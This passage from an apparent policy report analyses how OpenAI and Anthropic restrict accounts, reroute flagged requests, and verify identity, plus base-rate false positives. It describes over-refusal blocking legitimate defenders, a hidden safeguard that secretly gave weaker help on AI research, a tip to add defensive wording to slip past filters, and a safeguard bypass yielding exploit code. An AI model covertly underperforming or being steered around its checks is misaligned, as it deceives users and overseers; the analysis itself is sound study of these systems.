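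Child-safety campaigners want OpenAI to go further. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, an account of the institute's findings, urges the company to identify teenagers much faster or require stronger age checks before giving users access. To identify teenagers faster, OpenAI would have to judge accounts on less history, which would probably misclassify more adults as teenagers unless the system also became more accurate. Fowler also wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until its protections work. ChatGPT would then have no teen version, and an adult whom the system mistook for a teenager could lose the whole account, as can happen on Claude.

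## Cybersecurity and biology limits that depend on the account

OpenAI and Anthropic both send some cybersecurity requests to weaker models, and Anthropic does the same with some biology requests. On Anthropic's Fable models, an older model answers the flagged message, and the switch lasts at most for the rest of that conversation. But when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, repeated flags could move a programmer's whole account to an older model, regardless of what the programmer asked next.

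### From flagged message to restricted account

GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code, was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, roughly the ability to automate attacks on reasonably well-defended systems. OpenAI wasn't sure the model could do this but couldn't rule it out.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes an early version of the two-tier filter that the company later used for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI set the first tier to catch at least 90 percent of cybersecurity content. The second tier sorts that content by risk:

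- *Low-risk dual use* has a plausible legitimate or educational purpose but could help an attacker.
- *High-risk dual use* includes complex exploitation techniques and scanning for weaknesses on a large scale.
- *Harmful actions* include stealing passwords and running malware on other people's systems.

After judging content, OpenAI adds up the results for each account as "strikes", and experts review the more serious cases. OpenAI considers how much harm the account's activity could do and what the user seems to intend, but it does not list the signals or say how many strikes lead to a penalty. The user may get a warning, lose access to advanced cybersecurity capabilities, or lose the account.

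A user can also face restrictions without showing any sign of malice. OpenAI requires people who frequently use the model for high-risk dual-use work to verify their identity if they want to keep that capability. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, do such work every day. The system is therefore working as designed when it requires identity verification from a penetration tester who has done nothing wrong.

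### The February 2026 rerouting

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, some subscribers complained that it was slow. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user guessed that launch-day demand was the cause. Another accused OpenAI of using false cybersecurity alarms to lock people out.

A week later, a subscriber to the expensive Pro plan found a different explanation. The model had suddenly slowed down and begun to feel different while the subscriber was working, according to *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and saw that GPT-5.2 had produced the answer, and later reported that the rerouting had returned even after an identity check.

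Users had to investigate for themselves because OpenAI hadn't finished building the notices that tell users when a request has been rerouted. OpenAI said at the time that only the latest test version of its command-line tool showed these notices, and that its other products would follow within days. Anyone using those other products could easily have concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was a bad model.

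It is unclear how many people OpenAI rerouted by mistake. On its safety page, the company forecast that "a very small portion of traffic" would be affected, but it gave no count of affected accounts. One commenter said that OpenAI had flagged users because of a software bug and had apparently fixed it, which may explain some of the mistakes.

Users were still reporting false alarms in April, so a bug in February can't explain all the complaints. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a commentator's guide to the system, collects reports from programmers working on login code, network protocols and website cookies. One user was tidying up an interface, and another was preparing an entry for a machine-learning competition. OpenAI's collaborators on the project told the first user that the report would help them tune the classifier. These complaints show that the filter could flag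 ordinary programming, but not how often it did.

Vaughan advises programmers to state a defensive purpose, for example by asking the model to review the auth module for weaknesses "so we can fix them before release" rather than to "find vulnerabilities in the auth module". This may well get the request past a filter, but an attacker can add the same words, so they are very weak evidence of who is asking.

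### The plan to judge requests instead

OpenAI acknowledged that identity checks wouldn't suit everyone. It planned to move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases" but gave no date. It hoped that very few users would need to join Trusted Access for Cyber, its program for vetted users.

OpenAI has continued to use account-level measures since then. In April, Vaughan said that repeated flags still led OpenAI to reroute all of a user's requests until the user joined the program or the restriction lifted. The extra checks that OpenAI described in June could also apply to all of an account's requests. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, applies stricter refusals to accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Request-level checks may now handle more everyday cases, but OpenAI hasn't published figures that would show whether they do.

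OpenAI also has a good reason not to move entirely to judging each request on its own. In the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, it concluded that looking at whole campaigns reveals serious cyber risk better than looking at single actions does. If it ignored earlier requests, it would miss the pattern that worries it most.

### Trusted Access for Cyber and its tiers

In February, a programmer who had lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex could regain it by verifying their identity. OpenAI now calls this program Daybreak and introduced two levels, Blue and Red, in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates on the leading companies' models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that its safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work".

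The table summarizes the access levels that OpenAI now describes on its help page.

| Level | What the user gets | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | General models with normal safeguards | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, but not on Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol | Individuals and organizations |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on those models too, plus specialist cybersecurity models | Approved organizations, with rare exceptions for individuals |

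A freelance security researcher can pass an identity check and still face the normal safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue members.

Blue approval makes little difference to the most sensitive requests, even on the models it covers. OpenAI tested how often its models would help with advanced techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of these requests with normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. The specialist model GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also trained the model itself to refuse such requests. The test doesn't measure how much Blue helps with more routine work, such as analysing malware.

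Individual applicants must be adults with a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they undergo a government ID check, know-your-customer checks and a review of "additional trust signals such as device health". OpenAI also considers what applicants want to do and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, and it can reject applicants who complete every step.

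Individual members also need a hardware security key, a physical device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI originally said this requirement would start on September 1, 2026, but later gave existing members until October 1, according to its help page. Members who don't comply go back to standard access.

The rule addresses the risk that a thief who takes over a trusted account also gets its privileges, much as the political hacker with stolen API keys worked under the names of Anthropic's customers. A thief with only a password cannot get past a hardware key. But the required security settings also turn off password login and ordinary email recovery, so a member who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

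### When one customer can cut off the rest

OpenAI's API creates a further problem, because the account holder is often not the person typing. Suppose a company sells a coding tutor to 2,000 students and sends all their questions to an OpenAI model through one account. If one student repeatedly tries to write malware, OpenAI sees the requests coming from the company.

If the company labels each student's requests with a *safety identifier*, OpenAI can restrict one student without restricting the others. Without the labels, OpenAI can't tell whether 50 suspicious requests came from one student or from 50.

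Labels matter even if none of the students is misusing the tutor. Suppose each student triggers one false alarm a year. Together, the students would trigger about 38 a week. The company could be cut off every week for crossing a threshold that no honest student would reach alone, unless OpenAI adjusts the threshold for traffic volume. OpenAI hasn't published its thresholds, so a business can't check whether it does.

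A customer who crosses a threshold may get errors instead of answers from the affected models for up to seven days. OpenAI mentions human review and warnings when it describes cutting off a labelled user, but not when it describes cutting off a whole organization.

Some businesses have *zero data retention* agreements, under which OpenAI does not keep their conversations. These businesses are subject to the same account-level rules, but OpenAI can also block their individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that it can't review these conversations later, so it has to act while they are happening.

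The tutoring company can't avoid these problems by joining Daybreak, which covers only a customer's internal work. It would have to look into OpenAI's separate program for partners. Labelling users is much easier, but it gives OpenAI a record of which requests came from the same person.

### Fallback on Fable and Opus

When Anthropic's classifiers flag a biology request on a Fable model, Opus 5 answers it instead. Flagged requests about offensive cybersecurity techniques go to Opus 4.8, an older model.

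A classifier mistake can affect more than one answer. After a fallback, Anthropic keeps the conversation on the Opus model until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the message that triggered the classifier stays in the conversation and can trigger it again. Anthropic suggests editing that message before retrying. API customers have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request stops.

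Anthropic expected many mistakes when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries at first, rather than delay the model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. In effect, biologists put up with the errors so that everyone else could have the model sooner.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that reduced biology fallbacks from Fable 5 to Opus by about 85 percent in its tests. People asking about symptoms or lab results should now see far fewer of them. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic also keeps a "safety margin", blocking some requests that are very likely harmless.

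The 85 percent figure covers all fallbacks, including requests Anthropic meant to block. Suppose 100 biology requests a day fell back at launch, and Anthropic meant to block 10 of them. After the update, 15 fall back. If those still include the intended 10, mistakes have dropped 94 percent, from 90 to 5. The 10 could include a request from a toxicologist developing a medicine, because Anthropic means to block dual-use work even when the person asking is honest.

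For cybersecurity, Anthropic tells Fable users to "expect high fallback rates" but gives no number.

Anthropic initially hid one of Fable 5's safeguards. If the model detected work on building advanced language models, it could give less effective help without notifying the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the outcry and the company's apology in June. Anthropic had reasoned that a visible safeguard has to be sturdier and takes longer to build because people can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. But users affected by those errors couldn't report them because they didn't know about them. Anthropic now tells users when it switches models.

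### The undisclosed trust signals

So far, this is a request-level system. Anthropic could make it partly account-level by using "account trust signals", because the same message might then trigger a fallback for one user but not another. Anthropic mentions these signals in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* but not on its help page for Fable, and it does not say what they are. It's therefore unclear whether they affect Fable, or how much they already affect Opus.

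How Anthropic judges accounts elsewhere offers some clues. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher who reached Claude from an unsupported region through US virtual infrastructure and an automatically generated account. For its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic considers what an organization does, whether Anthropic can confirm its identity, and whether someone could force it to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

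Anthropic hasn't confirmed that it uses location, identity or type of work to decide when a request falls back, though all three would be natural trust signals. It also hasn't said whether it considers an account's age or the times of day its owner is active.

The verification program now has three levels (Defense, Red Team and Specialized), and individuals can apply only for Defense. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, about as long as one of OpenAI's temporary API restrictions lasts. When Anthropic approves access for a Team plan, every user on the plan gets it. An employee can therefore gain access through their employer's approval. Similarly, a student using the coding tutor can lose access if OpenAI finds traffic from the company that runs it suspicious.

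### What the published figures measure

Account scoring can mistake a legitimate user for a misuser whether or not the content filter put that user's requests in the right category. For example, a filter might correctly label a penetration tester's requests as high-risk dual use, and the provider could then wrongly conclude from those requests that the tester is a criminal.

In OpenAI's test of its reasoning monitor, the monitor was right about 37.1 percent of the user prompts it flagged and 24.1 percent of the model responses it flagged. These precision figures are low, but OpenAI built the test from difficult material, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier monitor had missed. It also chose to accept more false alarms in order to catch more dangerous content. The monitor's precision on ordinary traffic could be higher or lower.

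The test counts a flag as correct if the content is high-risk dual use or harmful, even when the user is an honest penetration tester. A monitor with perfect precision on this test could therefore still flag thousands of legitimate users.

| Published figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 37.1% and 24.1% precision | Whether OpenAI's monitor categorized difficult content correctly | Whether the user was a misuser |
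| About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | How often Anthropic's filter acts | How many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes |
| 1.5%, 2.0% and 95.0% completion | How often OpenAI's models help with advanced requests | How many legitimate users can get the better access |
| "A very small portion of traffic" | OpenAI's forecast of rerouting | How many of the rerouted users were legitimate |

Only the last of these figures has much to do with account-level restrictions, and it is a forecast without a number. None of them measures the share of legitimate users who lose access because of their account's record.

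Errors in the content filter can also become errors in the account score. If OpenAI's monitor mistakes a programmer's login code for an attack, the programmer may get a strike. Correcting the filter later won't fully help the programmer unless OpenAI also removes the strike.

### Who bears a mistake, and for how long

A hypothetical example shows how the two designs distribute the effects of the same filter's mistakes. A web developer and a penetration tester each send 200 legitimate requests a week. The filter wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the developer's requests as attacks, and 5 percent of the tester's. Under the request-level design, the provider sends only the flagged requests to a weaker model. Under the account-level design, the provider ignores occasional flags, but after five in one week it moves the account to the weaker model for all of the next week.

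| | Web developer | Penetration tester |
|---|---|---|
| Average false alarms per week | 1 | 10 |
| Request-level: weaker answers per week | 1 | 10 |
| Account-level: chance of losing the following week | 0.4% | 97% |
| Account-level: average weaker answers in that week | 0.7 | 195 |

The account-level design is slightly better for the developer, who will probably never notice the difference, but much worse for the tester. The filter makes ten times as many mistakes about the tester's requests as about the developer's, and under the account-level design those mistakes result in the tester getting almost 300 times as many weaker answers as the developer gets.

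The calculation assumes that false alarms occur independently, but they probably come in clusters. A web developer who spends a week repairing a login page may trigger the filter repeatedly because the work resembles penetration testing, and then face tighter limits the following week.

The real systems also differ in how long a mistake lasts.

| System | Who bears the mistake | How long it lasts |
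|---|---|---|
| Fallback on Anthropic's Fable models | The person in that conversation | One answer, or longer if they stay on Opus or the filter reacts again |
| OpenAI's account-level rerouting of GPT-5.3-Codex | The account's owner, on every request | Until they join the trusted access program or the restriction lifts |
| OpenAI's API, with labelled users | One end user | Up to seven days |
| OpenAI's API, without labels | Possibly every user of the business | Up to seven days |

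For an honest user, a mistake about one request is usually easier to live with than a mistake about the whole account. It's also easier to diagnose, since the user can see which message caused the trouble and rephrase it. But attackers can rephrase too, and they can split a project into requests that each pass on their own. A provider that gives up account-level checks accepts more of this risk.

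A provider can use an account's history as evidence but restrict only the kind of request that worries it. OpenAI's stricter refusals on GPT-6 Astra come close to this, because they target dual-use cybersecurity work. A web developer whom OpenAI wrongly considers high risk could still use Astra to build an online shop. A penetration tester in the same position could still use it to write invoices, but would lose its help with most of their paid work.

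## Know-your-customer proposals for frontier models

OpenAI and Anthropic let some restricted users regain access by proving who they are. Know-your-customer proposals would often require that proof before the provider has any reason to suspect the person.

The proposals differ mainly in whom they would check. The narrowest would check companies that rent enough computing power to train a *frontier model*, one of the most capable models of its time. Others would check developers and specialists who want access to certain capabilities of a finished model. The broadest would check ordinary chatbot users.

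The main argument for checking identity is that it makes a ban harder to escape. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that identity checks deter misusers, and that people who lose access would have to pass the check again to return. Ban evasion is a real problem, since Alibaba and the operator of the virologists' platform both came back soon after Anthropic banned their accounts. If every account needed its own passport, Alibaba would have had to find thousands of people willing to lend theirs. A company with its resources might manage that, but probably not quickly.

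### Buyers of computing power

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checks on the customers of cloud companies that rent out AI chips. The proposal was meant to close a gap in US export controls. The US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US cloud companies had no duty to find out who was renting them.

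Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban on such rentals, partly because China would then build its own capacity or find access elsewhere. They also see an advantage in renting over exporting chips, which a seller can't take back, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time.

The scheme would apply only above a threshold, a total number of calculations that the government would set and regularly revise. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate each customer's total. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations and one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. In an hour, the chip performs

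4 × 10^14 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 operations.

A customer would therefore reach the threshold after about 69 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for more than nine months. A student who rents eight chips for a weekend uses 384 chip-hours, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

The cloud company would verify each customer above the threshold, keep records and report anyone who matched a government list of high-risk profiles. The government could also order the company to refuse service. Cloud companies already know how much computing each customer uses, so Egan and Heim argue that this requires no privacy trade-off. But the companies would still have to collect proof of identity. Ordinary people would lose very little privacy, since almost every customer above the threshold would be an organization.

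The scheme covers the training of new models, so it would do little about the misuse that account scoring is meant to catch, such as a hacker using Claude to break into a bank. A customer could also split a training run among several cloud companies to stay below the threshold, much as people split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Egan and Heim want the companies to cooperate to prevent split training runs.

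In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require US cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity requirement had no computing threshold, so a foreigner renting one small server could face a check. Cloud companies would also need some information from their American customers to tell who was foreign.

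The Commerce Department had not finalized the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the rule's AI reporting requirement. The revocation left the rule's future unclear, but it didn't affect the January 2021 order behind the identity requirement.

### Developers and specialists

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan proposes vetting people who want access to a finished model's dual-use capabilities. Shah and colleagues suggest that a company first decide which uses it will allow and ask applicants what they intend to do, as many research institutions do before dual-use experiments. The company could then ask for a government ID, search terrorist lists and news coverage, and examine the applicant's past queries.

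After approving someone, the company would keep monitoring the account. Shah and colleagues borrow several warning signs from finance, including connections from high-risk countries, a sudden rise in use and a change in the account's owner. They note that a company may have to prohibit VPNs to determine users' locations reliably. A ban would also burden people whose employers require a VPN.

Under DeepMind's plan, an applicant could face behavioral scoring as well as an identity check. A user with a valid passport and an honest purpose could still be denied access because a filter had misjudged their earlier queries.

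Shah and colleagues also describe a way to check fewer people. The company could offer the full model widely and require permission only when someone tries to use a dual-use capability, so most customers would never be checked.

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposes that providers rely on proof that is harder to fake than a user's stated purpose, since an attacker can easily lie about that. Providers would sort sensitive answers into categories and decide what proof each category requires.

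| Risk | Example from biology | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | None |
| Moderate | Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method | ID check |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certificate |

Suppose a user asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. The system classifies the answer as high risk and checks the account for a biosafety certificate. It releases the answer if it finds one and otherwise prompts the user to supply one. When the classification is uncertain, the system might release the answer but log the exchange more closely.

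Wybitul argues that offering verification would be a clear improvement for people whom filters already refuse. If the provider requires it only for requests it would otherwise block, users can get verified or accept the refusal as before. But this holds only if the provider doesn't start blocking more requests, which it might well be tempted to do because a refusal seems less harsh when the user has a way around it.

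The burden is greater when a provider demands proof for answers it used to give freely. Wybitul considers a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens and estimates it would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. The share of users affected could be much larger. If everyone asked about pathogens equally often, a person who sent 100 queries would have a 57 percent chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.9915^100). In practice, biologists, nurses and students probably ask most of these questions, so fewer people would face a check, but those who did would need the answers for their work or studies.

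Wybitul acknowledges that nobody had tested whether classifiers could sort answers into these risk categories, and that some harmful knowledge may be inseparable from knowledge that honest researchers need. The system would also link real names to requests, which risks surveillance. A certificate, like a passport, doesn't show what its holder intends to do.

OpenAI introduced a simpler check for developers in April 2025. Before an organization can use some of its most advanced models through the API, someone has to verify the organization with a government ID from a supported country. OpenAI said it added the check because a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules.

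One person's ID can verify only one organization every 90 days. A freelancer who runs API accounts for three small clients would need about six months to verify all three, unless the clients used their own IDs. The check gives OpenAI a named person to contact but no information about the people who use the organization's product, such as the 2,000 students in the earlier coding tutor example.

### Who has to show ID to use a chatbot

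Ordinary chatbot users can face identity checks too. OpenAI says on its help page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it occasionally asks for a government ID to confirm that someone is eligible to use its services, and it makes no exceptions.

Anthropic has published more about its checks, which it began introducing in April 2026, but its descriptions of who gets asked are inconsistent.

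| Where the description appeared | Who may have to verify their identity |
|---|---|
| Spokesperson, April | A small number of users whose activity suggests fraud or abuse |
| Spokesperson, June | A small group whose accounts Anthropic has flagged but not banned |
| Privacy policy in force from July 8 | Users of consumer plans, "in certain circumstances" |
| Help page, August | People using certain capabilities, people selected in routine checks, and businesses |

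The help page is the best guide because it covers the whole program, while the spokespeople described users who had aroused suspicion and the June statement was about the new privacy policy. Anthropic says a person can also see a verification request as part of "routine platform integrity checks", so a request doesn't necessarily mean that the company suspects them. Anthropic also checks suspected resellers and people who seem to be in unsupported regions.

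Businesses can also face identity checks. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reports that the July policy doesn't apply to business subscriptions, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* confirms this. But the policy describes how Anthropic handles consumers' data and doesn't exempt businesses from checks. By August, Anthropic was asking some businesses for a legal name, address and registration number, along with a representative's photo ID. Anthropic's *K12 Terms* likewise require schools to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify who they are.

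Some news coverage wrongly called the whole program age verification. Anthropic's age check is separate and runs through Yoti, which tells Anthropic only whether a user passed or failed. Persona runs the identity check, and Anthropic can access the identity documents when it needs them, for example to review an appeal.

It is unclear how many Claude users have had to verify their identity. In June, the Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar described them as "a small subset of users", but that could still be a large number of people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that, as of November 12, Anthropic had not disclosed how many identity checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed after them.

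### The June 2026 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and was for the general public, while only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an export control order from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order.

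The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including the US citizens whom the order allowed to keep using them. Its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

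The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that many, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code.

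Anthropic had an interest in finding the problem minor. It also objected to the process, because the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a clear procedure for doing so.

The government relaxed the order in two stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos. Anthropic dates that approval to June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

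By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. Programmers got Fable back after about two and a half weeks, but the new classifier flags more harmless requests than before during routine coding and debugging.

### Would identity checks have kept people connected?

Prove, which sells identity verification, argues that Anthropic had to cut off every customer because it could not remove access by nationality. Prove has a commercial interest in this argument, but Anthropic gives the same reason for the shutdown. If Anthropic had already checked its users' identities, most of them would probably have kept their access.

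An ordinary identity check often doesn't establish nationality. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driving licences in most US states don't show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them.

Banks don't have to check citizenship either. According to Winston & Strawn's *Trump Administration Considers Requiring Banks to Collect Citizenship Information From Their Customers* (2026), the ID a US bank collects is almost always a state driving licence. Anthropic could have checked every customer as carefully as a bank does and still not have known whom the order covered. The Trump administration had considered making banks collect citizenship information but had taken no formal action when the law firm wrote.

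Even perfect records of nationality would have preserved access only for the Americans. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic has 1,000 users, of whom 270 are US citizens living in the United States, 10 are US citizens living abroad and 720 are foreign nationals. Suppose also that half the citizens would verify their identity with a passport and the rest with a driving licence.

| What Anthropic has on file | Users who keep access |
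|---|---|
| No proof of nationality, as in June | 0 |
| A passport or a driving licence for every user | 140 |
| Proof of nationality for every user | 280 |

In this example, 72 percent of users lose access whatever Anthropic does. Identity checks would have let most users keep access only if most were American and could prove it.

Restricting access by nationality is also difficult when the customer is a business. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may have to stop foreign employees from reaching a restricted model indirectly, for example through an internal tool that sends requests to the model. Even if Anthropic had verified an American company and the American manager who opened its account, a Canadian engineer there could still use the model through the company's own software. To comply without cutting off the company's access, Anthropic would need to know the nationality of everyone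 using that software, or trust the company to check.

### Would they have made exclusion easier?

Gizmodo reports that when Anthropic's new privacy policy drew attention in June, some users suspected the company might use identity checks to bring Fable back for US citizens only. Techzine also suggested that the motive could be to restore the two models.

Shihipar replied that the policy was "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". The dates support this, since Anthropic announced the identity checks in April and updated its policy on June 8, four days before the order arrived.

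Records that a company collects for one purpose can later be used for another. If Anthropic had known every user's nationality on June 12, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off only foreign nationals. American companies would have lost nothing directly, and there might have been less pressure to settle the dispute quickly. This is speculation, although the first users to regain access during the dispute were US organizations.

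If Anthropic had checked every user's identity, an American with a passport on file would probably have been better off, but a programmer in Germany would still have lost access to Fable, perhaps for longer. The shutdown is therefore a poor argument for universal identity checks, unless the aim is to make access depend on nationality.

### Russian and Chinese passports

Later in 2026, some users began to suspect that Anthropic was already excluding people by nationality. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from people who lost their accounts immediately after uploading a Russian passport. One was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before he lost his account. Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences.

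Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explains that Anthropic's published rules, which don't mention nationality, exclude anyone physically in an unsupported region, such as Russia or China. They also exclude companies registered there, including all their employees wherever they work, and companies controlled by people or organizations from those regions.

A Russian living abroad could break these rules without realizing it, for example by working remotely for a Russian employer. The complaints therefore don't establish that Anthropic bans people because of their nationality. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that no independently verified evidence showed nationality alone was responsible.

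Chinese users' experiences are also evidence against a simple ban by passport. Some told EconoTimes that they kept using Claude after showing a Chinese passport. Another passed a check on October 31 but lost the account after a second review on November 12. These different outcomes could result from inconsistent enforcement or from rules that depend on other facts about each user.

Anthropic may treat a passport as a sign of where someone lives. That would fit Meduza's report that the bans affected people living outside Russia without a residence permit elsewhere. If so, a Russian in New Zealand might be less likely to be banned if they submit a New Zealand driving licence instead of a passport, since the licence is some evidence of living there. But Anthropic accepts either document and doesn't suggest that one is safer.

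Anthropic has not commented on the complaints. One banned user in Georgia published a letter that mentioned "a large number of signals" and a review by staff but didn't identify any of the signals. An earlier version of the help page listed "account creation from an unsupported location" among the possible reasons for a ban after verification, but Anthropic had removed that reason by August.

### Scope, proportionality and missing documents

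The fairest check requires documents from few people and has a good chance of preventing serious harm. Proposed and existing checks vary widely in both respects.

| Check | Who has to show documents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Organizations that rent huge amounts of computing | Misses misuse of finished models |
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Covers even the smallest foreign customers |
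| Shah and colleagues, Wybitul | People who want dual-use capabilities | Honest specialists may lack the right credentials |
| OpenAI's organization verification | One person for each organization | Doesn't identify the people behind each request |
| Anthropic's identity checks | Selected users and businesses | Users can't tell what will trigger a check |

Some honest people will fail any check, so checking more people wrongly excludes more of them. If 1 percent of honest users can't complete the check, a provider that checks 10,000 people who want help with advanced virology will wrongly exclude about 100. Checking 100 million chatbot users would wrongly exclude about a million, most of whom only wanted help with things like emails and homework. The larger check might catch a few more people who intend misuse, but probably not 10,000 times as many.

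By this standard, a check required only when someone requests a dangerous capability is much easier to defend than a general check. OpenAI's trusted access program for cybersecurity works roughly this way, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's routine checks are harder to assess because the company hasn't explained how it chooses whom to check or what harm the checks prevent.

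Compulsory ID checks have also met political resistance. According to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* (2026), Wisconsin's governor, Tony Evers, vetoed an age verification bill in April 2026 because of the privacy risks of collecting IDs and biometric data. The bill dealt with age rather than misuse, but a law requiring chatbot companies to identify their users would raise the same objection.

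Many people don't have the documents needed for an identity check. AFI (2019), a network of financial regulators, reported that about one billion people had no officially recognizable identity, most of them in developing economies. The figure is old, and many of these people probably don't use chatbots. Still, they include refugees and stateless people, who may have no government willing to issue them a passport.

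Having an identity document may not be enough either. Anthropic refuses expired documents and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a new licence in the post could fail the check. An earlier version of the company's help page told users to have a phone or a computer with a camera ready, but the August version mentions only a phone.

A provider can reduce these exclusions by letting staff consider other evidence. Wybitul proposes manual approval for researchers who can't get the usual certificates. Anthropic invites people to contact it after they have used up their verification attempts, but doesn't say whether it would then accept a different kind of proof. OpenAI refuses to make exceptions, so an honest user without acceptable ID could have no way to keep their account.

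## False positives when misuse is rare

When misusers are rare enough, even a good score flags mostly legitimate users.

### From base rate to precision

A hypothetical provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to misusers. Its risk score flags 90 percent of the misusers' accounts (the *detection rate*) and 1 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 900 misusers' accounts and 99,990 legitimate ones, or about 111 legitimate accounts for each misuser's account. Its *precision*, the share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers, is 900 out of 100,890, or about 0.9 percent.

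The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed. Let π be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. A randomly chosen account has a probability of π × *d* of being a flagged misuser and (1 − π) × *f* of being a flagged legitimate user. Precision is the misusers' share of all flagged accounts:

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

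In the example, that is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or about 0.9 percent.

Doctors use the same formula for screening tests. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, points out that most conditions doctors screen for are rare, so many positive results are false. Computer security researchers have also known about the problem for decades. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson argued that intrusion detection software needs a very low false positive rate to be useful. According to Erbacher, none of the data-mining detectors fashionable at the time proved viable, because they raised too many false alarms.

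The invented score is quite good. It flags misusers at 90 times the rate it flags legitimate users, which is a likelihood ratio of 90. But legitimate users outnumber misusers 9,999 to 1, so the score still flags about 111 legitimate users for every misuser it flags.

The table shows how precision changes with the base rate and the false positive rate if the provider always catches 90 percent of misusers.

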